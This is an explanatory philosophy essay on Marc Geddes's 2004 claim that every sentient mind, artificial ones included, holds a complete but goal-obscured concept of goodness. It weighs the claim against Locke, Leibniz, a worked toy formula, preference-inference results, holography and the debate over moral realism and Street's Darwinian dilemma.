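# Is a complete concept of goodness present in every mind and hidden by its goals?

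## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The presence claim is that every mind that has experiences already contains the whole of one true morality, and that minds differ in how good they are only because their own goals get in its way. People make a weaker version of this claim in ordinary talk. When a manager has bullied his staff for years, a colleague may say that deep down he knows better. The colleague means only that this man knows bullying is wrong. If the presence claim is true, the manager also has the rest of morality in him, and so does every other mind that has experiences, including those of his staff, dogs, and any machine that can feel.

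Confucian, Buddhist and Christian thinkers held closely related views for centuries. The version that covers artificial minds comes from Marc Geddes, who posted it in May 2004 to SL4, a mailing list about future artificial intelligence. Geddes was thinking about how to build a machine far cleverer than its makers that would still treat them well, a practical problem that occupied much of the list.

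### SL4 and the meaning of "Friendliness"

SL4 was a list for people who already knew the basics. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, and noted that advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again. Newcomers could try the chat room, which SL4 advertised as "sometimes newbie-friendly". SL4 also had a wiki, where Geddes had put a sketch of his theory. Because Geddes was writing for experienced readers, he could use the list's central term, Friendliness, without defining it.

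Eliezer Yudkowsky had defined "Friendly AI" three years earlier, as a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that hoped to build one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for artificial intelligence that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The term described outward behaviour and did not commit anyone to a particular design, such as copying the human instinct for friendship into a machine.

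That left a large question open, since people disagree about which behaviour is friendly. Yudkowsky wrote that if you ask twenty futurists, you get twenty answers. His own quick summary was an end to involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, which he said would make sense to other humans but not to a young AI. He also wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. It is hard to see where such an AI would get the right idea if not from its programmers.

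In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (May 2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and should act where those wishes agree. This requires nothing of non-human minds. Geddes instead relied on something he thought the machine would share with its makers from the start.

The SL4 list had already argued over whether a mind can produce its own values. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had posted a critique of the institute's guidelines, which he thought inadequate. According to Hibbard's *SIAI critique*, one defender replied that the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values, and Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values. If Hibbard was right, a machine must start with some values to reason its way to goodness, and in Geddes's theory every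 mind starts with the same ones.

### Geddes's post of 20 May 2004

Geddes (2004), in *More musings*, starts from holograms. Cut an ordinary photograph in half and each piece shows half the scene. Cut a hologram in half and each piece still shows the whole scene, less sharply. Real holograms do behave roughly like this. Each patch of the plate records light from the whole object, so a fragment works like a smaller window onto the same view. (A smaller window also allows fewer angles, and a detail visible only from one edge of the plate can vanish from the fragment. Geddes leaves this complication out.)

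He then maps the hologram onto the mind. The scene stands for a thing in the world, the hologram for the concept of that thing, and each fragment for one individual's grasp of the concept. The sharpness of the fragment's image stands for how well that individual understands the concept. If so, even a creature of very low intelligence would have some understanding of every concept, however abstract, because it would have a blurred picture of the whole. Raising its intelligence would sharpen the picture without adding any new part.

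Geddes then applies the idea to Friendliness. He thinks people can say something about the morality of a machine vastly more intelligent than they are. People may be unable to define good and evil, but they more or less recognise both, and he takes this as a sign that they hold a blurred copy of the complete picture. In his view, a machine that keeps improving itself would see the same picture in ever higher resolution. Its morality would be better than ours but still recognisable, and machine and human would share a "common frame of reference".

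Two days earlier Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, had sent the list an interview in which Yudkowsky used nearly the same phrase. Yudkowsky says there that anyone who can see Gandhi as an ideal, and not just as a man with strangely different goals, shares "a common moral frame of reference with Gandhi" (Emerson 2004, *The SIAI Voice*). Geddes credits "Eli's recent posts" with sparking his ideas but does not say which posts, so the similarity may be a coincidence. More importantly, Geddes drops a condition that Yudkowsky includes. Yudkowsky limits his remark to those who can recognise Gandhi as an ideal and leaves open whether some minds cannot.

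He does so by way of a formula, which he calls the Fundamental Theorem of Morality:

Universal Morality x Personal Morality = Mind

Universal Morality is the single, complete picture of goodness. Personal Morality is a second picture, made up of the arbitrary goals a mind has because of its particular body or hardware. In humans, these are the limits and drives that evolution left behind. The "x" stands for the interaction of the two pictures when one is laid over the other. The result is a mind, or more exactly its goals, which are a blurred image of goodness with arbitrary elements mixed in.

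The formula looks like algebra, but the post contains no proof of it and no rule for carrying out the multiplication. It mainly separates Universal Morality, which is the same in every mind, from Personal Morality, which varies and which Geddes describes as having many degrees of freedom. Any difference between two minds must therefore come from Personal Morality. But the formula doesn't determine what the shared factor is. Suppose, as a toy example, that two minds come to 6 and 10. The shared factor could be 2, with personal factors of 3 and 5, or it could be 1, with personal factors of 6 and 10. Any shared factor except zero will do, provided the personal factors make up the difference. So even if every mind is a product of this kind, Geddes would still have to show by other means what the shared part contains and whether it deserves to be called goodness.

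Geddes thinks the most important thing about the theorem is its implication for all sentient minds, which he states in capitals: "THE WHOLE OF UNIVERSAL MORALITY IS ALREADY THERE". He then softens this a little by saying that the entire concept of goodness is "in some sense" present in everybody, but he does not explain in what sense.

On this view, Personal Morality acts as a filter, and a mind becomes better by adjusting the filter to let more of Universal Morality through, without having to acquire goodness from outside. Geddes names two methods, self-discipline and changing the biology of the brain, the latter to the point of making people "post-human". He gives the designers of an artificial mind the job of finding the Personal Morality that lets the most through.

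The post gives two inconsistent explanations for why a mind sees goodness unclearly. The first half attributes the blur to low intelligence, so a cleverer mind sees goodness more clearly for that reason alone. The second half attributes it to the mind's own goals. A brilliant machine with terrible goals should therefore see goodness very sharply under the first explanation, but hardly at all under the second. Geddes combines the two by speaking of a single "mind/morality/goal system" that improves as a whole, but intelligence and goals may not improve together. The difference matters to anyone building such a machine. They can wait for it to become good if intelligence is enough, but if its goals filter what it sees, they have to get that filter right. Geddes takes the latter view when he describes the designers' task.

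The post is also more tentative than its capital letters suggest. Geddes twice makes his conclusions conditional on the hologram analogy being valid, and he gives no reason to think it is. He looked for reasons later, in the arguments for objective morality he sent to the same list in *Geddes's final hurrah* (Geddes, 2005) and in a 2008 imaginary dialogue, *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*. By then Yudkowsky had named him, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (Yudkowsky, 2008), among those who expect any AI to arrive at the right morality on its own.

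### Four claims in one

The presence claim is really several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others:

- There is one morality, the same for everyone.
- It is in every sentient mind.
- All of it is there, and not just a part or a beginning.
- A mind's own goals are what hide it.

Whether there is one morality depends partly on what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes two senses. In the descriptive sense, a people's morality is the code of conduct they actually put forward, and there are many moralities and no universal one. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational persons would put forward under certain specified conditions. Geddes needs something like the normative sense, but it does not fit his claim perfectly because he speaks of sentient minds, and a mouse can feel pain without being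 able to put forward a code.

His picture of a single goodness that minds see well or badly also suggests moral realism, the view that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A realist might say that torturing a child for amusement would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it. But realism doesn't imply that these truths are present in anyone's mind. There are truths about prime numbers that no one has ever thought of, and there could be moral truths like that.

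The claim that morality is in every sentient mind goes well beyond moral nativism, the view that some moral knowledge or moral capacity is inborn. A nativist might hold that small children object to an unfair share of cake before anyone has taught them about fairness. That view is about human beings, and if it is true, evolution could explain it. Geddes's claim also covers minds that did not evolve, provided they are sentient, meaning that they have experiences. A program that plans cleverly but feels nothing is therefore not a counterexample, however badly it behaves. Defenders could use this limit to dismiss awkward cases, so critics should ask how defenders know which machines feel.

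The boldest part of Geddes's claim is that the entire concept of goodness is present. A concept is what a mind uses to sort things into those of a kind and those not. Someone with the concept of a prime number can tell that 7 is prime and 8 is not, but may not know whether 91 is (it is 7 times 13). This person has the whole concept in the sense that the rule settles every case, but not in the sense of knowing all the answers. A cruel man might have the whole concept of goodness in the first sense and still be unable to say what he owes to his employees. Much of the everyday evidence for goodness deep down, such as a bully's flash of guilt, would fit just as well with his having only a small part of the concept.

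The last part concerns the goal system, which determines what a mind pursues and how it ranks outcomes. When a woman turns down a better-paid job to stay near her sick father, her goal system has ranked his company above the money. Most goals are means to others. She may want the money for a house and the house for a quiet life. If she wants the quiet life for its own sake, it is a final goal. Geddes blames moral failure on personal goals like these, and some failures do look like that. Yudkowsky describes a man called Fred who wants to kill Steve and says he means to protect other people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, his own plan would horrify him. Here a desire gets in the way of a moral belief that Fred already has. But people also do wrong because they don't know the facts or because it never occurred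 to them that someone would be hurt, and it is implausible that all of this comes from their goals. Fred's case also gives no reason to think that he has the rest of morality hidden behind his hatred.

Philosophers disagree about whether a mind that removed its filter and saw goodness clearly would then act well. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least a little, to do it. Motivational externalists hold that a person can judge an act right and not be moved at all. If someone finds a wallet, says he ought to return it, and keeps it without any reluctance, an internalist will doubt that he meant what he said, while an externalist can accept that he did.

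Yudkowsky took the externalist side about machines. In an exchange published in Caplan (2016), he listed "moral internalism is false" as part of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. If Yudkowsky is right, a machine could have a complete concept of goodness and no motivation to act on it. The presence claim could still be true, because it is about what a mind contains, but Geddes's hopes for a superintelligence would fail. Even if internalism is true, it isn't enough to secure those hopes, since it guarantees only some motivation towards the good, and a stronger desire can outweigh it.

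## What would it mean for goodness to be present but hidden?

Geddes wrote that the whole of goodness is "in some sense" present in every mind. The claim is plainly false in some senses, and in others it is true but no more interesting than the fact that people can learn chess.

### Five ways for goodness to be in a mind

Suppose a landlord called Ruth turns off her tenants' heating in January to save money, and a neighbour says that all of morality is in her anyway. The neighbour could mean at least five things.

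Ruth might have morality as stored content, the way she has the telephone number of her childhood home. She hasn't thought of the number for thirty years, but it is still in her memory and the right prompt would bring it back. In that case, her brain would already hold a record of what she owes to her tenants, strangers, animals and people not yet born, or at least rules that settle all these questions.

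She might instead have an inborn disposition. Descartes once suggested that ideas may be innate in the way that gout runs in a family, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* (2008). A baby in such a family is born with a tendency to develop gout later, not with gout itself. Ruth may likewise have been born with a tendency to become a decent person, and greed or a bad upbringing may have stopped it from developing.

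Or the neighbour may mean that Ruth could work morality out for herself, just as anyone who can add could work out that 18,467 plus 9,305 is 27,772, even if they had never done that sum before. This reading requires only that careful reasoning would lead Ruth, like any other mind that reasons, to her duties. Her mind need not contain any record of them or any tendency to do them.

The claim that Ruth could learn morality from someone else is much weaker. She could also learn Portuguese, but nobody would say that Portuguese is already present in her mind, hidden by her English.

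Finally, Ruth may understand goodness perfectly but not care about it. If someone asks her which of her acts wronged her tenants, she gets every case right, just as an atheist can know what a strict church forbids on Sundays. Her understanding is hidden only from people who judge her by what she does.

How to improve Ruth depends on which of these is true of her. A reminder might bring back a memory, and better surroundings might help a disposition develop. If she only has to work morality out, she needs time to think; if she has to learn it, a teacher; and if she already understands it, a motive. Geddes expects goodness to "shine through" once a mind's own goals stop interfering. That fits a memory or a disposition that something is holding back, but not a mere capacity to learn, because a mind with only that capacity would still have to learn what goodness is after the obstacle was removed.

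### Locke's objection and Leibniz's marble

Two philosophers disagreed about most of these readings around 1700. One of them, John Locke, argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) against the common opinion that every human mind is born with certain principles stamped on it. He began with principles of logic, such as "whatever is, is". Small children have no notion of this principle, and Locke found it close to a contradiction to say that a mind has a truth imprinted on it and does not perceive it. His opponents could answer that children know the principle implicitly. Locke replied that this can only mean that they can come to understand it, and in that sense every theorem of mathematics is imprinted on them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a dilemma in which innateness is either a real alternative to learning from experience, but obviously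 false, or trivially true.

Locke thought moral principles were even less likely to be inborn than logical ones. Nobody asks why a thing can't both be and not be, but someone who hears for the first time that he should treat others as he would like to be treated may sensibly ask for a reason. Locke thought an inborn principle would need none.

The obvious defence is that people can know a rule and still break it. Locke accepted this for offenders who fear shame or punishment, because their fear shows some respect for the rule, but not for a whole society that breaks a rule openly. He wrote that Greeks and Romans left unwanted infants outdoors to die, without pity or remorse. He could not believe that they all knew this was wrong and also knew that everyone around them knew it.

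Locke also complained that believers in inborn moral principles never listed them. He then found a list by Lord Herbert of Cherbury, but it didn't satisfy him. One of its five principles was that virtue joined with piety is the best way to worship God. If "virtue" means whatever a country happens to praise, Locke said, the principle is false. If it means doing what God commands, the principle is true, but it tells people only that God likes them to do what he commands, so a person could be sure of it without knowing what to do.

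This objection still counts against Geddes, who calls what all minds share "Complete Goodness" but doesn't say what it contains. If every mind contained only the thought that good things are worth pursuing, a saint and a torturer could share it and disagree about everything else, including which things are good.

Locke also answered people who said that custom and education can obscure the inborn principles. He argued that if the principles can't be erased, everyone should see them clearly, and if they can, small children and illiterate people should see them best, since they are the least affected by other people's opinions. He thought that everyday observation ruled out both possibilities.

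The German philosopher Leibniz (1704) answered Locke in *New Essays on Human Understanding*. He was amazed that Locke confused "obscured" with "blotted out". A mind contains much that it isn't aware of, including nearly all of its memories at any given moment. If learning can leave knowledge in the mind without the mind being aware of it, Leibniz asked, why couldn't nature do the same? He is surely right that it could, which answers Locke's charge of near-contradiction but doesn't show that nature has done so.

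Leibniz then offered a reading between Locke's two extremes. He thought truths are in us as dispositions, much as Hercules would be in a block of marble whose veins already trace his outline. A sculptor would still have to work hard to uncover and polish the veins, but Hercules would be "in a way innate" in the block. A mere capacity would be like marble without veins, or like wax, which takes any shape equally well.

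Leibniz held that moral knowledge is innate in the same way as arithmetic. People have to prove most of it, and the proofs don't come to mind at once. Because morality matters more than arithmetic, he thought, God has also given people instincts that lead them straight to "a part of what reason commands". But passions resist these instincts, prejudices obscure them and customs distort them. If geometry conflicted with our passions and interests as much as morality does, he said, we would dispute and violate it almost as much, despite Euclid's proofs. In reply to Locke's point about the missing list, Leibniz asked whether anyone had yet given a full and accurate list of the axioms of geometry.

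The remark about geometry comes very close to Geddes's filter. But Leibniz's theory supports Geddes less than it seems to, partly because Leibniz used the word "innate" so broadly. He applied it to every truth that a mind can derive from its own resources, including all of arithmetic and geometry. Locke had treated this consequence as absurd, but Leibniz accepted it. In that sense, morality is in Ruth the way the answer to a long division problem is, provided that people can prove moral truths as they prove theorems. Locke and Leibniz both believed that they can, but the comparison with arithmetic will do little to reassure anyone who doubts it.

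Leibniz also didn't extend his claim to all minds that have experiences. In his view, animals learn only from one instance to the next and never grasp necessary truths. He allowed that most animals are naturally gentle towards their own kind, but a dog that is gentle with other dogs has at best a small part of morality.

Veins also belong to particular blocks, so a quarry could hold one block veined for Hercules, another for Medusa, and many with no figure at all. Leibniz could trust God to have veined human souls correctly, but Geddes has to explain why every mind that can feel, however it came about, should have the same veins. His post doesn't try to. A disposition is still the best thing for him to claim, because a stored code that everyone can consult looks false, and a capacity to learn is too weak a claim to merit his emphasis.

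### Putting numbers into the formula

In Geddes's formula, a mind is the product of Universal Morality and Personal Morality. If each mind is a single number, as in the earlier example of 6 and 10, almost any number can be the shared factor. To see whether a richer description does better, we can give each mind three scores for how strongly it cares about relieving suffering, keeping promises and collecting stamps. A helper scores (4, 2, 0), and a collector scores (1, 0, 8).

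In the simplest case, each mind's filter has its own three numbers, and each number multiplies one score. A 1 leaves a concern unchanged, a number between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a 0 blocks it.

If the helper is simply good, then goodness is (4, 2, 0) and her filter is (1, 1, 1), which changes nothing. But then no filter can produce the collector, because his stamp score is 8, goodness has a 0 there, and 0 times any number is 0. For the formula to produce him, goodness must have a nonzero stamp score. The table shows four ways to do this.

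| Shared "goodness" | Filter that yields the helper (4, 2, 0) | Filter that yields the collector (1, 0, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 8) |
| (1, 1, 8) | (4, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| (4, 2, 8) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 1) |
| (−4, −2, −1) | (−1, −1, 0) | (−0.25, 0, −8) |

A pure filter, then, cannot add goals, just as coloured glass can remove red light from a beam but can't add red to a beam that has none. The first row of the table works only because the collector's "filter" multiplies his interest in stamps by 8, which makes it an amplifier. If filters may only weaken or block, each number in goodness has to be at least as high as the highest matching score in any mind, as in the third row. This is harmless with stamps, but if we added a fourth score for enjoying other people's pain, a single sadist with a 9 would mean that Universal Morality also had to score at least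 9 for sadism.

Geddes partly avoids this problem because he also says that a mind is an image of goodness "mixed with arbitrary elements", which suggests that a mind can add goals. If it can, goodness can go back to being (4, 2, 0). The collector's filter lets through a quarter of the concern for suffering and blocks the promises, which gives (1, 0, 0), and the collector adds (0, 0, 8). This is a more sensible picture of a person, but it makes the shared part less necessary, because a filter of (0, 0, 0) and a large enough set of added goals will produce any mind, whatever goodness is.

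Even without additions, the formula fits many moralities equally well. If goodness is (4, 2, 1), the helper is nearly perfect and the collector is badly distorted. If it is (1, 1, 8), stamps are most of what matters, so the collector is nearly perfect and the helper has a moral blind spot. Both versions reproduce the two minds exactly. In the last row, the shared factor is a dislike of everything the helper values, and each mind's filter reverses it, so the helper does good only because of her personal goals. Forbidding negative filters would rule this out, but then a mind that wants others to suffer could not come from a goodness that favors relieving suffering.

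Studying more minds won't settle the question, because each new mind adds three scores but also a filter with three unknown numbers. Even after a million minds, any shared factor with no zeros in it will still fit all of them.

The zeros in the filters cause a different problem, which is that they can't be undone. The collector's filter has a 0 for promises, so his own weight for promises is also 0. Suppose a psychologist knows his filter exactly and tries to recover the shared goodness by dividing his weights by it. For suffering she gets 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4, and for stamps 8 divided by 8, which is 1. For promises she has to divide 0 by 0, and any number would fit. If the filter had been 0.01 for promises, a small weight would have remained, and she could have scaled it back up. In Leibniz's terms, a filter that only weakens goodness obscures it but leaves it in the mind, while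 a filter with a zero blots part of it out.

A defender could answer that the collector still has the original behind the filter, just as a projector still holds a slide when a card covers the lens. That may be true, but then his mind contains more than the product. The formula leaves out the original, which is the part that matters, and someone still has to find it.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the parts

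The scores are another weak point because people have to infer a mind's goals from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify those goals.

Suppose a man on a diet eats a doughnut. He may have wanted the doughnut more than he wanted to be thin, or he may have wanted to be thin and been bad at resisting. To describe such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. Their theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can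 ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. The theorem holds even for an observer who already knows what the man would do in every situation, so watching him for longer would not show which explanation is right.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out absurd planners like that one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. They showed that, given a reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the man values nothing and just behaves as he does. Another is that he is perfectly rational and his only goal, at every moment, is to do exactly what he is doing. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which he wants the opposite of what we thought and reliably chooses what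 he wants least. The program for the reversed version is barely longer, because it only adds two minus signs. They also argued, without a full proof, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide behaviour into goals and planning, while Geddes further divides the goals into a part that all minds share and a part peculiar to each. An observer would have to separate goals from planning before separating the shared goals from the rest. In the reversed explanation, as in the bottom row of the table, two reversals cancel out.

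The theorem covers only what an observer can learn from behaviour, and people who could look inside a brain might learn more. If neuroscientists found a working record of tenants' rights in Ruth's brain, they would have evidence of stored content that they could never get from watching her.

Armstrong and Mindermann also noted that people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Neither observation nor simplicity could produce this agreement, so they concluded that people must share further assumptions, which they called "normative assumptions", about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A defender of inborn morality might welcome this conclusion, but assumptions that help people understand each other may fall far short of a complete morality. The agreement is also only partial. In a study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians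 explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

### What a cut hologram keeps

Geddes rested his argument on the hologram, and a piece of a hologram does show the whole scene, though less sharply and from fewer angles. In *Holography*, a page on a physics reference site, Nave uses photographs of a chess pawn in front of a king to show how much the angle matters. The pawn appears to the right of the king when seen from the left side of the hologram, and to the left when seen from the right side. Viewers of a large hologram can move their heads to see things that were hidden, but a small corner gives them much less room to move.

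The lost angles weaken Geddes's argument more than the blur does. A better lens or a cleverer mind might correct the blur, but neither would reveal a coin behind the king if the fragment has no angle from which the coin is visible. Similarly, someone might see clearly what he owes his family but have no angle on what he owes foreigners. Greater intelligence might then make him more ingenious in caring for his family without showing him what he owes foreigners. If minds are like pieces of a hologram, that counts against the claim that each contains all of goodness.

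How the scene gets into the hologram also matters. A plate shows nothing under any light unless it was first exposed to light from an object. Geddes doesn't say what exposes a mind to goodness. If upbringing does, minds learn morality, and Locke could agree. If evolution does, there is no reason to expect the same concept of goodness in a mind that didn't evolve.

Holography does involve multiplication, but it relies on a known factor, which Geddes's formula lacks. To record a hologram, an experimenter combines light from the object with a second beam, the reference beam. To view it, she shines the reference beam through the plate again, which in effect multiplies the recorded pattern by that beam. A set of university optics notes, also called *Holography*, expands this product into three parts: the reference beam passing straight through, a copy of the light from the object, and another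 copy that shows the object turned inside out. Early holograms suffered from unwanted light from the inside-out image. Emmett Leith and Juris Upatnieks solved this in 1962 by bringing the reference beam in at an angle, so that the images came out in different directions. They could do this because they knew the beam and controlled it. Nobody knows Ruth's Personal Morality in that way, so nobody can use it as a reference beam to recover what her mind contains.

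Finally, a hologram records whatever was in front of it. Geddes says that even a very simple mind has some understanding of every concept, which must include revenge and humiliation. Leibniz held a broader version of this idea, in which each part of the universe represents all the rest from its own point of view. If he was right, every mind represents goodness along with everything else. A mind that became more intelligent would understand all of it more clearly, but would still need some other source for its goals.

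### What a test would need

To make the presence claim testable, its defenders would have to say what goodness contains before they look into anyone's mind. They needn't list everything, given Leibniz's point about geometry. A few definite items would do for a start, such as that it is wrong to break a promise to someone too weak to complain. But the items have to rule something out, or the defenders could call whatever they find in any mind the blurred image.

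They would also have to choose a reading of "present" and say what evidence would count against it. This looks possible if goodness is present in the way Leibniz's veins are. Researchers could teach some learners to share fairly and others to give everything to the strongest, with the same amount of teaching. If the learners' minds are like wax, both groups should learn equally well. If their minds have a vein for fairness, the first group should learn faster, and the second should drift towards fair sharing after the teaching ends. This would still only be evidence about one item in one kind of mind. To support the whole claim, the result would have to hold for the other items too, and in minds very unlike ours. The researchers would also need to decide which of those minds are sentient before seeing how they behave.

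The filter needs a separate test. Suppose researchers could weaken filters, moving every number in them towards 1. The two moralities that fitted equally well would then predict different changes. If the shared goodness is (4, 2, 1), the collector should become kinder, start keeping his promises and lose most of his interest in stamps. If it is (1, 1, 8), he should hardly change, while the helper should lose most of her kindness and become interested in stamps. But this test works only if the researchers can tell that they have weakened a filter without checking whether the person has become nicer. Alcohol, for example, makes some people gentle and others violent. If a defender says that it removes the filter in the gentle drinkers and strengthens it in the violent ones, no drinker's behaviour could count against the claim.

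## Is this the same as moral realism?

The presence claim is about what minds contain, while moral realism is about whether some moral claims are true. A person can accept either one and reject the other, even though Geddes sounds like a moral realist.

Philosophers disagree about how much realism requires. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, requires only that some moral propositions are true. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism more strictly, as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include desires and gut feelings as well as considered judgments. Geddes needs something like Street's definition, because he thinks a mind can be wrong about goodness no matter how happy it is with its own goals.

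This independence has limits. Whether Ruth wronged her tenants by turning off the heating depends partly on what they wanted, and a realist can say so. If they had asked for a cold house to save on bills, she might have done nothing wrong. But a realist denies that the answer depends on anyone's verdict about what she did, even the verdict that everyone would reach after long reflection. (Theories that define moral truth by ideal agreement therefore don't count as realist in this sense.)

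Natural law theorists such as Aquinas accept both realism and a form of presence. They think that moral truths hold for everyone and that every human being has at least a basic grasp of them. Some other realist theories don't require morality to be in every mind. Richard Boyd thought that moral facts are natural facts, which people learn about gradually, much as scientists learn about the rest of nature. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, defends "robust realism", on which moral truths are not natural facts and cause nothing.

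Error theorists reject realism. They think people who call an act wrong mean to state an objective fact, but are always mistaken because there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie gave the classic defence of this view in 1977. The view is compatible with the idea that children learn all their morality from the people around them. Richard Joyce is an error theorist too, but he takes seriously the idea that evolution gave humans an inborn tendency to make moral judgments. If it did, everyone might be born with a leaning towards the same false morality. *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (Hopster, 2018) describes a similar view held by Michael Ruse, who thought the illusion was useful because people obey moral rules they take to be objective, and this helps them cooperate.

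| | Morality is in every human mind | Morality is not in every human mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks** | Natural law | Boyd's naturalist realism or Enoch's robust realism, without inborn morality |
| **No moral claims are true in that way** | An inborn morality that is a shared illusion, as Joyce's view allows | Mackie's error theory, without inborn morality |

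The table covers only human minds because none of these philosophers claimed as much as Geddes. Natural law comes closest, but it attributes only a basic grasp of morality to human beings, while Geddes attributes a complete concept of goodness to every mind that has experiences.

### The Moon and Fermat's last theorem

Even if every mind contained the thought that cruelty is wrong, and felt that this was an objective fact, the feeling could come from how minds work. Similarly, almost everyone sees the Moon as bigger near the horizon than high in the sky, even people who know about the illusion, yet a pea held at arm's length covers it equally well in both positions. The Moon would stay the same size even if every creature with eyes saw it grow. Levy and Weinshtock Saadon argue in *Evolutionary debunking of (arguments for) moral realism* that if natural selection explains why morality feels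 objective, this undermines the arguments for realism that start from how morality seems to us.

Shared belief would be better evidence for moral realism if minds had come to it independently. If creatures on unconnected planets, with very different bodies and histories, all had the same detailed morality, realists could reasonably count that in their favor. Even then, the agreement might have another explanation, since any creatures that depend on each other's help may do better if they keep promises and punish cheats.

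A claim's being true also doesn't mean that it is present in anyone's mind. Fermat's last theorem was true throughout the three and a half centuries mathematicians took to prove it, yet most people alive then had never thought of it. Leibniz would have said that they had the capacity within them to work it out, but that follows from his view of human reason, not from the theorem's truth. Similarly, everyone alive may commit some serious wrong every day without anyone having noticed.

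### What presence would give a realist

Realists would still have good reason to want the presence claim to be true, because they have trouble explaining how anyone knows moral truths. People know about chairs because chairs reflect light into their eyes, but a moral truth that causes nothing can't affect anyone's eyes or brain. Philosophers have a similar problem with numbers, known as the Benacerraf-Field challenge. Enoch thinks the strongest version of the moral problem is to explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truths as often as realists think they do, if those truths have no influence on us.

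If every mind already contained the whole of morality, people wouldn't need to detect it from outside. Ruth could find out what she owes her tenants by setting her greed aside. But realists would still have to explain how the correct concept got into every mind. If every baby were born holding a sealed envelope with next week's winning lottery numbers in it, the envelopes would explain how people came to know the numbers, but not who had put them there. Leibniz could answer that God put the concept in our minds. For people who don't want to rely on God, the obvious candidate is evolution, and Street argues that evolution makes the realist's position worse.

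### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that saw danger to their lives as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason for violence, would leave fewer descendants than creatures that valued their survival and their offspring. Human values look much as one would then expect. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay help, and that someone who harms them on purpose deserves to be shunned or punished. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

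Street thinks people inherit crude tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than beliefs such as "one ought to help those who help you". These tendencies shape their judgments, along with culture and reflection. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, our considered morality would have been very different. She admits that such evolutionary stories are speculative and presents her argument as conditional on their being roughly right.

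Realists then have to say whether the pressures that shaped our values had anything to do with moral truth. If they didn't, Street says, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides carry their boats. A few boats might arrive, but only by luck. The realist may answer that people can reflect on their values, as a sailor can use a compass. Street replies that people can test a value only against other values, which the same pressures shaped. We can check the Moon's apparent size against a pea, which doesn't itself make the Moon look larger. On her account, we have no such independent check for our values.

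The alternative is that selection was related to moral truth. The natural version of this view is what Street calls the tracking account, which says that our ancestors had more surviving children because they could recognise moral truths. She proposes instead the adaptive link account, which says that moral judgments helped because of what they made people do. A mother who thinks she ought to feed her baby feeds it, and the baby lives whether or not her thought is true.

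Street thinks the adaptive link account is better science than the tracking account. It is simpler, since it doesn't need moral truths. It also explains more clearly how the benefit arises. Noticing a fire helps a creature avoid being burned, but a moral truth of Enoch's kind can't physically harm anyone, so it is less clear how noticing one would help. The adaptive link account also explains our apparent mistakes. People have a strong tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, though many reject this tendency when they think about it. Favouring relatives and likely helpers would have had obvious benefits for our ancestors, whereas a defender of the tracking account can't explain the tendency by saying that outsiders really do matter less.

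Street argues that her dilemma also applies to realists like Boyd, who think goodness is a natural fact. They can reply that perhaps evolution equipped us to notice goodness, as it equipped us to notice predators. Street then asks what determines which natural fact goodness is. If the answer depends on our attitudes, the view isn't realist in her sense. If it doesn't, our beliefs about which fact it is were also formed by creatures under selection, so the same dilemma applies to those beliefs.

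Street's premise is also a problem for the presence claim. If thinking lions would have had a very different morality, what people find when they look inside themselves may be only the morality of one kind of primate. Hopster discusses the biologist Jeffrey Schloss, who doubts that such creatures are possible, because a capacity for morality may evolve only in long-lived, highly social species whose young need years of care. If so, moral creatures would be more alike, but that wouldn't mean that actual lions, which also have experiences, have a morality.

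Geddes could answer that all the tendencies Street describes belong to Personal Morality, which he already says evolution produced in humans. But then he can't also use evolution to explain how Universal Morality got into us, and he gives no other explanation in his post.

### Third-factor replies

Several realists have answered Street by proposing a "third factor" that connects our values with moral truth, although our ancestors never detected that truth. A third factor can make two things rise together when neither causes the other, as sunshine does with ice-cream sales and sunburn. Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection made creatures value what helps them survive, so if survival is good, selection pushed them towards valuing good things, even though it worked only on who lived and who died. Enoch calls this a "pre-established harmony", Leibniz's term for God's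 arrangement by which mind and body correspond without affecting each other.

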